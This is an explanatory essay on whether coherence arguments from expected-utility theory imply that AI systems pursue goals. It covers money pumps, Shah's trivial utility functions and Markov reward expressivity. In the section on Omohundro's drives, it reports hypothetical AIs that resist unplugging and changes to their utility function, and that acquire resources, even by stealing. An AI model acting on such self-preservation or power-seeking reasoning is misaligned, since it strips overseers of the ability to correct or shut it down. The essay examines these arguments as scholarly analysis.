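# Does pressure toward coherent preferences make an AI pursue outcomes?

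## The argument from coherent preferences to goal-seeking AI

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose preferences break certain consistency rules will do worse, by its own preferences, than it could have done. Economists and philosophers developed such arguments to defend a theory of rational choice. Since about 2007, some researchers worried about the risks of AI have used them to predict that capable AI systems will come to act as if they were maximising some quantity, and so will pursue goals in the world, protect themselves and gather resources, whatever their designers intended. Critics accept most of the mathematics but deny that this prediction follows from it. The disagreement is over what an agent's preferences are about.

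### Preferences, bets and utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm, or a chess program. An agent prefers A to B if it would take A when it could have either. Few choices lead to a certain result, so preferences also have to cover lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, leaving home without an umbrella is a lottery over getting wet and staying dry.

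In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) considers a bet on a fair coin that wins 10 pounds on heads and loses 4 on tails. Its expected monetary value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 pounds, so a gambler who took it many times would make money. But suppose the agent has only 4 pounds left and needs them for the bus home. Let its utilities, which measure how much it wants each outcome, be 0 for declining the bet, 6 for winning and −8 for losing the fare. The expected utility of the bet is then 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1, which is less than 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility will decline the bet.

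### The four axioms and the theorem

In the bus example the utilities came from nowhere. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get them out of preferences alone, provided that the preferences obey four rules. Write L ≽ M when the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, and L ≻ M when it strictly prefers L. The rules, or axioms, are these:

- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. It never lacks a verdict.
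- *Transitivity.* If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity.* If L ≻ M ≻ N, then some gamble between L and N, with a high enough chance of L, is better than M, and some other gamble between them, with a high enough chance of N, is worse than M. An agent that satisfies continuity will accept a small enough risk of even a terrible result for the sake of something better.
- *Independence.* If L ≻ M, then mixing both with the same third lottery N, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was: pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1.

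The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes Ω. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, some function u gives each outcome in Ω a number, and those numbers fix how the agent ranks lotteries. Call the outcomes ω₁ to ωₙ, and let L(ω₁) be the probability that lottery L gives to the first of them, and so on. The expected utility of L is

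$$EU(L) = u(\omega_1)\,L(\omega_1) + \dots + u(\omega_n)\,L(\omega_n),$$

and L ≽ M holds if and only if EU(L) is at least as large as EU(M). The agent ranks lotteries exactly as someone would who calculated those sums and took the larger. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much like a temperature scale. The converse holds too: anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. Coherence means satisfying them.

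The theorem does not specify how the agent works internally. An AI system might store a utility function and calculate with it, or it might only choose as if it did. Bales distinguishes these two readings and uses the weaker, "as if" one, which is enough for predicting behaviour. The theorem also does not restrict what the set of outcomes, Ω, contains. Levine's example is the set of all complete courses of events from the first moment to the last, and much of the later dispute depends on this example.

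### How an incoherent agent loses money

The usual reason given for satisfying the axioms is that violating them can expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss.

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader offers a cherry for the apple and one cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers cherries to apples. The trader then offers a banana for the cherry and another cent, and the agent accepts again. Finally, the trader offers an apple for the banana and a third cent, and the agent accepts. It now has the apple it started with, but three cents less than if it had refused every trade.

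No utility function fits these preferences, since the apple's number would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's. Any consistent ranking of the three fruits would have stopped the pump. There are six such rankings without ties, and avoiding the loss gives no reason to choose one over another. The example assumes that the agent would rather have the three cents than not. In a note to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the technical explanation website Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responds that the cent can stand for the time the agent spent trading in a circle, which it could usually have used to get something else it wanted.

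Yudkowsky also constructs a money pump against agents that violate independence, based on the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a sure million dollars to a 90% chance of five million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of five million to a 50% chance of one million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u(1 million) > 0.9 × u(5 million). The second requires 0.45 × u(5 million) > 0.5 × u(1 million). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u(5 million) > u(1 million), which contradicts the first.

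This conflict can lose the agent money. Suppose a switch has two settings, a sure million and a 90% chance of five million, and starts on the sure million. A coin toss will decide whether the agent gets nothing (heads) or whatever the switch is set to (tails). Before the toss, the agent is choosing between a 50% chance of one million and a 45% chance of five million. It prefers the second, so it pays a cent to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, the agent prefers the sure million to the 90% chance of five million, so it pays another cent to move the switch back. It has wasted one cent if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

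### World states, histories and goals

Stating the argument about AI exactly requires a few more terms. A *world state* is how the world is at one moment, without a record of how it got that way. For example, a courier robot has brought a parcel to a fourth-floor flat, and at noon the parcel is on the doormat. A *history* is the whole sequence of observations and actions up to a given time. In one history, the robot saw the lobby, called the lift, rode up and put the parcel down. In another, it took the stairs and reached the same world state. Many authors call a history a "trajectory", but Levine uses that word for a complete run that also includes the parts of the world hidden from the agent. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible history, including histories that never happen.

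An *outcome* is whatever the agent's preferences rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines outcomes as the objects of non-instrumental preferences, meaning the things an agent wants for their own sake. By that definition, an outcome can be a world state or a history.

*Outcome-seeking* is narrower. An agent seeks outcomes when it chooses actions because they make certain later world states more likely. Many authors call such agents "goal-directed". If the lift is broken and the robot tries the stairs because the parcel would otherwise not arrive, the robot is outcome-seeking. A robot that presses the lift button, waits a fixed time, walks four steps and puts down the parcel wherever it is is following a procedure, though it may deliver just as many parcels on ordinary days.

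*Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of the same means, such as survival and resources, to be useful for many different goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent that wants to count grains of sand and one that wants to calculate digits of pi have different final goals, but both will get further if they continue to exist and have more computers.

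### The argument in four steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. Capable agents come under pressure to avoid sure losses.
2. So they come to act as expected utility maximisers.
3. So they seek outcomes.
4. So they seek power and resources.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, combined the first two steps. Earlier derivations of expected utility began with axioms, but Omohundro conceded that an AI system that had evolved in a complicated way need not obey them. He thought it was a much stronger argument that disobeying them leaves the system worse off. He rebuilt the case around "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. His example was a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. The driver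 would keep going in circles, wasting petrol and time even with no trader to exploit these preferences.

Omohundro attributed the pressure toward coherent preferences partly to evolution, but he thought evolution corrects only the mistakes that actually come up. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this habit from birds that evolved among such bumpers. A system that can examine and rewrite itself can look for such mistakes in advance. A later talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), added competition between economic agents, who profit from finding each other's irrationalities. Omohundro also noted there that a system will remove its own irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) went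 on to describe rational systems as a kind of attracting surface, toward which self-improving systems of every design move.

Step 4 is the best-known part of Omohundro's work. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves, to protect their utility functions from modification, to avoid harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro's standard illustration is a chess robot whose utility depends on how many games it wins. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If someone changed its utility function so that it also valued checkers, it would play less chess, so it has a reason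 to resist that too. Money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get money, even by stealing, although no one programmed it to steal or to defend itself.

Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. People have no drive to file their tax returns, even though filing them serves almost anything else they might want. Bostrom's own argument for self-preservation is more careful about its starting point. It assumes an agent that has "some final goal that extends some way into the future" and concludes that the agent has a reason to be around to pursue it. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. Theorems about which goals make power useful came later.

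None of these texts offers much support for step 3. Omohundro opens his AGI-08 talk by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. By this definition, the system already seeks outcomes before the money-pump argument is introduced, and avoiding sure losses only makes its existing goals more consistent. The chess robot example also assumes goal-seeking, because Omohundro chose a utility function that counts future wins, and the trouble with the power cord follows from that choice. These assumptions suit his aim of describing goal-seeking systems. They become a problem when someone uses the argument to show that AI systems will be goal-seeking in the first place.

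In the Arbital essay, Yudkowsky made a different and in one respect weaker claim, about how an advanced AI would look from outside. If a machine never visibly defeats its own purposes, people watching it will be able to treat it as if it had consistent utilities and probabilities. Its behavior might still be circular in ways too subtle for humans to notice. Yudkowsky concluded that expected utility is the sensible default framework for thinking about such a machine, and he knew of no rival with comparable support from so many different theorems. He said his own demonstrations were intuitive arguments for theorems, not proofs.

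His central example also starts with a goal. Robert, a hospital administrator, has 100 million dollars and a long list of ways to save lives. Suppose he wants only to save as many lives as possible. Then, apart from items too large for what remains of the budget, his spending must look as if he put one consistent price on a life, say 500,000 dollars. Otherwise he could save more people with the same money. He may never have thought of a price, and he may find the idea offensive. But the consistent price follows only because Robert wants to save lives, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that pure logic has not shown that he must want this. Bales, who reconstructs the argument from both men's work, also warns that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced than the reconstruction.

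Steps 1 and 2 also have critics. Bales reviewed the axioms and found money pumps in the literature for completeness, transitivity and independence, but none for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will keep paying a penny to escape a risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10%, 1%, 0.01% or smaller still. That may be odd, but the agent gets a little safety for each penny, so it suffers no sure loss. Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, denies that any theorem shows an agent must have complete preferences to avoid a sure loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness, and their theorem does not mention losses. Suppose someone has no preference between a job in Oslo and one in Lisbon, and a slightly higher salary in Oslo would not change that. A trader might move this person from the better-paid Oslo job to Lisbon, and then to the same Oslo job at the lower salary. The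 person can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. According to Thornley, an agent that can foresee the trades can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences. Bales mentions the objection in a note but suspects that the argument for completeness still succeeds, at least when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

Even if both steps hold, and pressure to avoid losses does produce AI systems that satisfy all four axioms, step 3 depends on which kind of outcome a system's preferences rank. Avoiding sure losses does not settle this. Each system would act as if it maximised the expected value of some function u over some set of outcomes Ω. If the members of Ω are world states, little more is needed to conclude that the system seeks outcomes. If they are histories, u can give its highest value to having acted in a certain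 way, whatever the world looks like afterwards, and some function of that sort fits any behaviour at all.

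## Why any behaviour maximises some utility function

Whatever an agent does, it maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to its actual history of behaviour and 0 to every other history. This simplest form of the objection appears in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. No record of behaviour can show that an agent is incoherent, because the agent might rank exactly that record above all others. AI Impacts credits the point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whose 2018 construction also covers what the agent would have done after every other history.

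### Shah's construction

Suppose we know an agent's whole policy. Write h for a history and a for an action the agent could take next. Shah defines

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and adds up these scores over all the steps. An agent that follows the policy for T steps scores 1 each time and T in total. No agent can score more than T, since no step pays more than 1. An agent that departs from the policy scores 0 at that step, so its total is at most T − 1. The policy therefore maximises U. (A rival policy that differs only after histories that never come up will tie, but it also behaves identically.)

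The courier robot follows a fixed procedure. U gives it 1 point for pressing the lift button, 1 for waiting, 1 for each of its four steps and 1 for putting the parcel down. If the lift is broken and the robot goes through the same motions in the lobby, it still gets the maximum score. If it took the stairs, it would score one point less. The score doesn't depend on whether the parcel arrives.

Shah had seen the idea before and pointed to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind. Leike and colleagues used it to show that some reward function would make an AI system behave as its users intend. Let H be the set of histories in which it does so. If H is not empty, a suitable reward function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Any optimal policy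 then produces behaviour from H with probability 1. Leike and colleagues called this example trivial, and went on to ask whether a learned reward model could represent such a function at all, or learn it from a reasonable amount of feedback. The proof works for any achievable set of histories, so a reward function also exists for a system that behaves terribly.

### When an episode can end early

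David Krueger, who co-wrote that agenda, noticed that Shah's function needs a correction. Once an agent departs from its policy, its utility has to stay at 0 for all later steps. Otherwise the agent can sometimes score higher by breaking the policy once and collecting more points afterwards, for example by avoiding something that would end the episode.

The problem appears even in a game of at most two steps. At the first step the agent can press Stop, which ends the game, or Go. Its policy is to press Stop and, if it ever reaches a second step, to beep. Following the policy scores 1 and ends the game. Pressing Go scores 0, but beeping at the second step then scores 1, so the two options tie under U. If the game has a third step, at which the policy is again to beep, pressing Go and then beeping twice scores 2. Following the policy still scores only 1, so it doesn't maximise U.

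Krueger's version assigns 1 only if the current action and every earlier action agree with the policy. Pressing Go then scores 0 at every step, while pressing Stop still scores 1. This repair always works. Any rival scores the same as the policy until the first step where their actions differ. At that step the policy scores 1 and the rival scores 0, and the rival scores 0 at every later step too. This holds whatever the agent observes. The set H in the earlier paper already worked this way, since a history that contains a forbidden act stays outside H whatever comes later. Shah accepted the point and said he had assumed an episode that never ends, for which either version works.

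### The twitching robot

Shah's best-known example is a robot that only twitches. He accepted that it could be a random number generator connected to motors, with no part that calculates utility. If we treat each random number as something the robot observes, its policy is a fixed rule in which the number determines the twitch. Under Krueger's version of the utility function, the robot is a perfect expected utility maximiser. But it doesn't seek outcomes. It has no use for money or computing power, and it won't do anything to stop someone from unplugging it.

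One reader objected that even a twitching robot might be a threat, because a broken robot can't twitch, so it would have a reason to gain control of resources. Shah agreed that this is true of a superintelligent robot that tries to twitch as much as possible, but the robot in his example isn't trying to do that. If it breaks down, we simply say it was maximising a function that gave the highest value to breaking down at that moment.

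Krueger's repair matters when the robot can prolong its own operation. Suppose its battery will last for ten steps, but at the fifth step it could plug itself in and run for a thousand steps in all. Twitching until the battery dies scores 10 under either function. Under Shah's original function, plugging in scores 0 for that step and 1 for each of the other 999, so a robot maximising that function would have a reason to survive. Krueger's repaired function gives no more points once the robot departs from twitching, so plugging in would leave it with 4. Twitching until the battery dies, which is what the robot actually does, therefore maximises the repaired function but not the original.

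Shah saw no contradiction in such a machine being intelligent, so the example may still matter even if only intelligent machines are worrying. Part of the machine might predict the world very accurately and know how to bring about many different results, without influencing which action the machine takes. He fully agreed that nobody would build this, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the axioms.

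### The fruit trader becomes coherent

The agent with circular preferences over fruit paid three cents to get back the apple it started with. If we rank whole histories, we can give the top rank to the one in which it makes all those trades and pays three cents, and by that ranking it has lost nothing.

A less blunt version of this move has a long history in decision theory, even though the move looks like cheating. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes a general scheme that turns any three-way cycle into a consistent ranking by splitting one option in two, according to what else was on offer. Suppose an apple is worth 3 when the alternative is a banana and 0 when the alternative is a cherry, while a banana is worth 2 and a cherry 1. The agent trades an apple worth 0 for a cherry worth 1, the cherry for a banana worth 2, and the banana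 for an apple worth 3. It gains 1 at each trade and pays a cent, which it values at only 0.01, so the trader hasn't exploited it.

Splitting an option in two sometimes seems quite reasonable. Filipović retells an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains would be cowardly. The cycle disappears if we treat staying at home as a coward and staying at home with a clear conscience as separate options, since they are different things to him. But the same method also works for Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but has odd feelings about car makers. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and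 Volkswagen to Fiat. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen", his preferences become consistent too. Broome worried that if every such redescription is allowed, no set of preferences would violate transitivity.

James Dreier argued in *Rational preference* (1996) that no behaviour could ever reveal intransitive preferences. Suppose someone takes X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday, and Z over X on Wednesday. These choices don't show that the Y she refused on Monday is the same option as the Y she took on Tuesday. The two were at least available at different times, and she may care about some difference between them. When Shah eventually read the essay, he thought it already had basically all the technical content of his own argument. Dreier also disliked the advice to maximise expected utility, because if your preferences break the axioms, you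 have no utility function to maximise, and if they satisfy the axioms, you are already maximising one.

Dreier still thought that some cyclic preferences are irrational. He proposed asking Maurice whether he cares that staying at home would mean turning down the mountains. If Maurice never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and doesn't care, his preferences are irrational. The answer depends partly on what Dreier called impractical preferences, which are preferences between options that nobody could ever actually choose between, such as going mountaineering and staying at home when the only alternative was Rome. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, doubts that the test picks out the right people. His Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her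 preferences seem as sensible as his, but asking her about home and the mountains would not reveal this. Dreier could extend the test to every pair of options, though Mamou thinks that would be a demanding standard for rationality.

Dreier's test needs some evidence about an agent besides its choices, but the coherence argument about AI relies on the "as if" reading of expected utility, which is about choices alone.

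### Why chance does not help

So far the argument has used only the transitivity axiom. Shah pointed out that when an agent's actions lead to known results, the theorem requires little else, because continuity and independence are about lotteries. The theorem might seem to constrain behaviour more under uncertainty, because the money pump based on the Allais paradox exploited a violation of independence.

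Independence requires an agent to ignore whatever two lotteries share. In the Allais case, the two settings of the switch share a 50% chance of winning nothing. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard noticed that this shared part disappears if outcomes are histories, because histories include the agent's actions. If the agent pays to move the switch, every history that can follow contains the payment, so "paid a cent, heads, won nothing" is a different outcome from "left the switch alone, heads, won nothing". In general, two different actions never have an outcome in common, so an agent never faces the kind of choice that independence is about. The axiom still applies to preferences between lotteries that the agent could only imagine, but those preferences are impractical in Dreier's sense.

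We can check this with the agent that wasted its cents. Its policy is to pay to move the switch, and to pay again to move it back if the coin lands tails. Under Krueger's version of the function, it scores 1 if the coin lands heads, because it then has only one decision to make, and 2 if the coin lands tails, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. An agent that pays at the start but leaves the switch alone after tails expects 1. An agent that never touches the switch, and so keeps its money, gets 0. The coin determines which history happens, but the function rewards only keeping to the policy, which the agent can do however the coin lands.

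Hibbard was asking what the designer of an ethical AI system would have to assume, rather than trying to undermine expected utility. He concluded that complete and transitive preferences over histories are enough. Any such preferences over a countable set of outcomes have a utility function that represents them. If the designer then ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the ranking automatically satisfies continuity and independence. Hibbard cautioned that an agent that violates those two axioms can still make decisions, but they may shift in unintuitive ways as the probabilities in its model of the world change.

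### What the objection proves

The objection has two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is aimed at outcomes. So the fact that a system maximises some utility function doesn't show that it seeks outcomes, and the argument from coherence to power-seeking fails at its third step.

Shah gave another reason why something must be missing from the argument for danger from AI. If the argument is good, it should also work in a world without chance, where the AI can predict exactly what will happen. In such a world, the theorem implies little more than that the AI's preferences are transitive. It would be very strange if we could conclude from this that the AI will take over the world.

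None of this shows that AI is safe, and Shah never said it did. He thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems because of what they want from machines. He also expected that a system with an explicitly written utility function would usually seek outcomes, because a function has to be fairly simple to write down, and simple functions tend to be about outcomes. In 2018 he suggested that researchers might try to avoid the problem by building systems that aren't goal-directed. He later decided that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, was more likely to produce very advanced AI than he had assumed. This moved him toward expecting powerful systems to be goal-directed, though he still didn't think it was clear that the method leads to goal-directedness. Yudkowsky's main reply, that training would remove a preference for running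 in circles, is also a claim about how people make AI systems and not about the axioms.

### What the theorem is good for

According to Shah, the theorem gives us a compact way to describe an agent's choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and we want to record how an agent would choose between any two of them. Without any axioms, we need a separate entry for each of the 45 pairs. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. If the agent also chooses between lotteries over these outcomes, there are infinitely many possible choices, so no list could cover them. But if the agent satisfies all four axioms, ten numbers are enough. The theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are, so it doesn't predict which outcomes an AI would rank above others, which is what the worry about AI concerns.

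A utility function is no longer a shorter description of behaviour when the outcomes are histories. If an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations at each step and runs for ten steps, there are 349,525 histories after which it has to act. Its policy can be written as a table with that many entries. Shah's function assigns a number to each of the two actions after each history, which makes 699,050 numbers. The function is therefore twice as long as the table, and we have to know the whole table before we can write the function.

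Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted Shah's argument but thought it overlooked the length of the program needed to predict a system. A program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch, and pick the one that the robot's utility function favours, but it would be much longer and no more accurate. By contrast, most of us would predict a chess program's moves better by asking what we would play if we wanted to win than by working through its source code by hand. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed when treating it as an expected utility maximiser is the best or shortest way to predict it.

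This seems an improvement on "maximises some utility function", because it rules out the twitching robot. Fernandez acknowledged that it also makes goal-directedness depend on who is predicting, or on the programming language. Shah replied that many of his relatives best understand their laptops as pursuing goals, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over. He also saw no conflict with his own argument, because he had wanted people to base their case for AI risk on goal-directedness and not on utility maximisation, and Fernandez was doing that. Fernandez expected most very intelligent systems to pass his test, but left the reasons for another occasion.

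*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines attempts to detect goals from a system's behaviour and from its internal states, and concludes that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. Shah needed only the much weaker claim that everything passes one particular test, which checks whether some utility function fits the system's behaviour.

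### Does it help to know what the agent would have done?

Another critic thought the slogan that all behaviour maximises expected utility was wildly misleading. He argued that the trick with histories doesn't work as well once we specify a system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning everything it would do in situations that never arise. We can often find this out, at least for machines, by running tests such as blocking the lift to see whether the courier robot tries the stairs.

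Shah conceded that with this information the claim is no longer empty, but whether he had to depends on what the information includes. A policy already specifies what the agent would do after every history, including one in which the lift is broken, and Shah's 2018 function fits all of that behaviour. Watching the robot with the lift blocked might convince us that it wants to deliver the parcel, but only because we assume that delivery by stairs and delivery by lift count as the same result. Without that assumption, counterfactual behaviour can expose incoherence only if it includes direct choices between whole histories, or between lotteries over them. A cycle in those choices would be a real cycle in the agent's preferences. But these are the impractical preferences described earlier, and no experiment can offer an agent such a choice without adding to its history.

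Shah didn't think his concession changed much. He might have to change the claim in his title from "coherence arguments don't imply goal-directed behaviour" to "coherence arguments don't imply AI risk". His target was an argument that assumes only that a future AI system is intelligent and coherent, and he asked how anyone could derive the system's counterfactual behaviour from that. He didn't object to the separate activity of studying a particular system to see how coherent it is and what it seems to be pursuing. The critic pointed out that even a bacterium swimming in search of food has to use limited resources efficiently, so the theorems should be relevant to it. Shah agreed, since in a case like that it's usually obvious what counts as a resource.

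## What must count as an outcome for coherence to rule anything out

The fruit trader pays three cents and ends up with the apple it started with. If its preferences are about whole histories, this violates no axiom. A coherence argument can rule out the trader's behavior only by limiting what its preferences may be about, and we can add limits one at a time to see which matter.

### The fruit trader again

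Suppose first that the trader ranks only the fruit and money it holds at the end, and that it knows the three offers in advance. It can finish with the apple and all its money, a cherry and one cent less, a banana and two cents less, or the apple and three cents less. It picks the last. It can no longer value the trades for their own sake, but its choice is still coherent if it likes apples best and doesn't care about money. It then ranks the first and last holdings equally, and the axioms allow it to choose either.

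Perhaps the trader doesn't look ahead, and accepts each swap because it strictly prefers the new holding to the old one. In that case, indifference to money can't make its choices coherent, since the apple would have to rank above itself, but a preference for losing money can. If the utility of a holding is the number of cents missing from it, the four holdings score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and every trade is an improvement. Nobody has exploited this trader, because it wanted to lose the cents.

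Suppose we also assume that more money is better than less, other things being equal. Ending with the apple and all the money is then strictly better than ending with the apple and three cents less, and the trader could have had the better outcome by refusing every offer. Coherence now rules out the trader's behavior, because no utility function over final holdings that rises with money can fit it.

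Coherence rules something out only if we assume that outcomes exclude the path taken to reach them and that the agent cares about some resource. Neither assumption is among the four axioms. The second alone isn't enough, because the trader whose taste for each fruit depended on what else was on offer cared about its cents and still gained from every trade.

Excluding the path from the outcome isn't always enough to rule out trading in a circle. Bales describes a similar trader that goes from an apple to a banana to a carrot and back to an apple, paying a penny each time. He makes it coherent by letting its preferences depend on the time. It prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. The trader needs only a clock, which is part of the world state, and no memory of its past trades. To exclude it, we have to count only the final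 holding as the outcome, or assume that its taste in fruit doesn't change over time.

### What world states leave out

The obvious way to exclude the path, defining outcomes as world states, also excludes many things that people sensibly want.

If you hand your neighbour 50 pounds, whether you have repaid a debt or made a gift depends on whether they lent you money earlier, not on where the money is now. Anyone who cares about keeping promises or about fairness cares about the path that led to a result. Suppose a doctor has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally. She thinks it equally good for either to get it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. If the outcomes are just "Ann has the kidney" and "Ben has the kidney", they have the same utility, and so does a 50% chance of each, so she can't coherently prefer the coin. Her preference can be coherent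 if "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because the doctor picked her" are different outcomes, but then the outcomes include the path.

Some aims require something to continue over time. The AI researcher Richard Ngo imagines a writer who wants a book to have at least one reader every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't settle whether the writer has succeeded, since records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo a smaller example, a musician who wants to play a whole song. The musician wouldn't get what they want by playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

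Adding a perfect record of the past to the world state doesn't fix this, because a state with a complete record contains the same information as a history and so allows all the trivial utility functions again. An outcome therefore has to include more than the world state but less than the full history, and we need some principle for choosing which parts of the path to include.

### Broome's limit on distinctions

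John Broome proposes that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In another version of his proposal, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but an agent must be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in such a way.

This gives sensible results in familiar cases. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who takes one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle, but there is a good reason to treat taking the big apple and leaving an orange as a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving a smaller one. The fruit trader has no such reason, because a cherry is the same whether the trader gave up an apple or a banana for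 it, so the trader's preferences really are cyclic.

Broome recognised that a follower of David Hume can't accept this standard. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) explains that a Humean believes no preference is irrational taken alone, not even a preference for the end of the world over a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some patterns of preference are irrational, including intransitive ones. Broome argued that this moderate position is untenable. To stop people from explaining away every cycle, we have to say that certain single preferences are irrational, such as caring which fruit you gave up for your cherry, and a Humean can't say that.

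Relying on Broome's principle seems to be an even bigger problem for predictions about AI. The coherence argument was attractive because it seemed to need no assumptions about what an AI wants, but with Broome's principle it needs a theory of which wants are reasonable. Even the right theory would only show that an AI with unreasonable preferences is irrational, and someone could still build one.

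### Rewards that forget the past

Reinforcement learning has a standard compromise between world states and histories, called a *Markov reward*. This is a number that depends only on the current state, the action the agent takes there, and sometimes the next state, not on how the agent got there. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these numbers over time, usually giving less weight to later ones.

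In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer who decides which policies are acceptable, considering only policies that respond to the current state alone. The designer then looks for a Markov reward that makes all the acceptable policies equally good and every other policy worse. They proved that no such reward exists for some environments and some sets of policies.

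For example, suppose the courier robot delivers one parcel each morning and one each evening, and each time it can ring the bell or knock. A customer wants one ring and one knock a day, in either order, so the acceptable policies are ring-then-knock and knock-then-ring. Their combined score includes one reward for each of the four possible acts: ringing in the morning, knocking in the morning, ringing in the evening and knocking in the evening. The two unacceptable policies, always ringing and always knocking, have the same combined score. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards are. The customer's wish is about how one act relates to the other, and rewards can't express it if the evening's reward doesn't depend on what the robot did in the morning.

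Abel and colleagues give an abstract version of this case with two states and two actions. They also give the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, which has the same problem. Their other kind of counterexample, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses, seems less important. It involves two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They always earn the same reward, so no reward function can favour one of them.

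Failures of this kind also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. According to Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), a reward with several components can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives an agent only one utility function.

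These results show that a restriction on outcomes can rule out some sets of policies. They don't give a defender of coherence arguments what they need, because an AI system follows only one policy. If Alice accepts a single policy, she can give 1 point for the action it takes in each state and 0 for any other. This makes her policy the best one, leaving aside states that the agent never reaches and episodes that can end early. Her reward function is Shah's function with states in place of histories. The fruit trader can still be defended in the same way, because a reward of 1 for accepting an offer and 0 for refusing it is a Markov reward. To rule out the trader's behaviour, we have to exclude its actions as well as its past from what counts as an outcome.

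### Is real behaviour ever incoherent?

Even if utility depends on states alone, Ngo argues that we still can't say what it would mean for an agent's observed behaviour to be incoherent. The four axioms are about choices that an agent *would* make, at one moment, between lotteries with known probabilities. The observed behaviour of an AI system differs from this in three ways. The system acts over a period of time, it relies on its own beliefs, and we see only the choices it actually makes.

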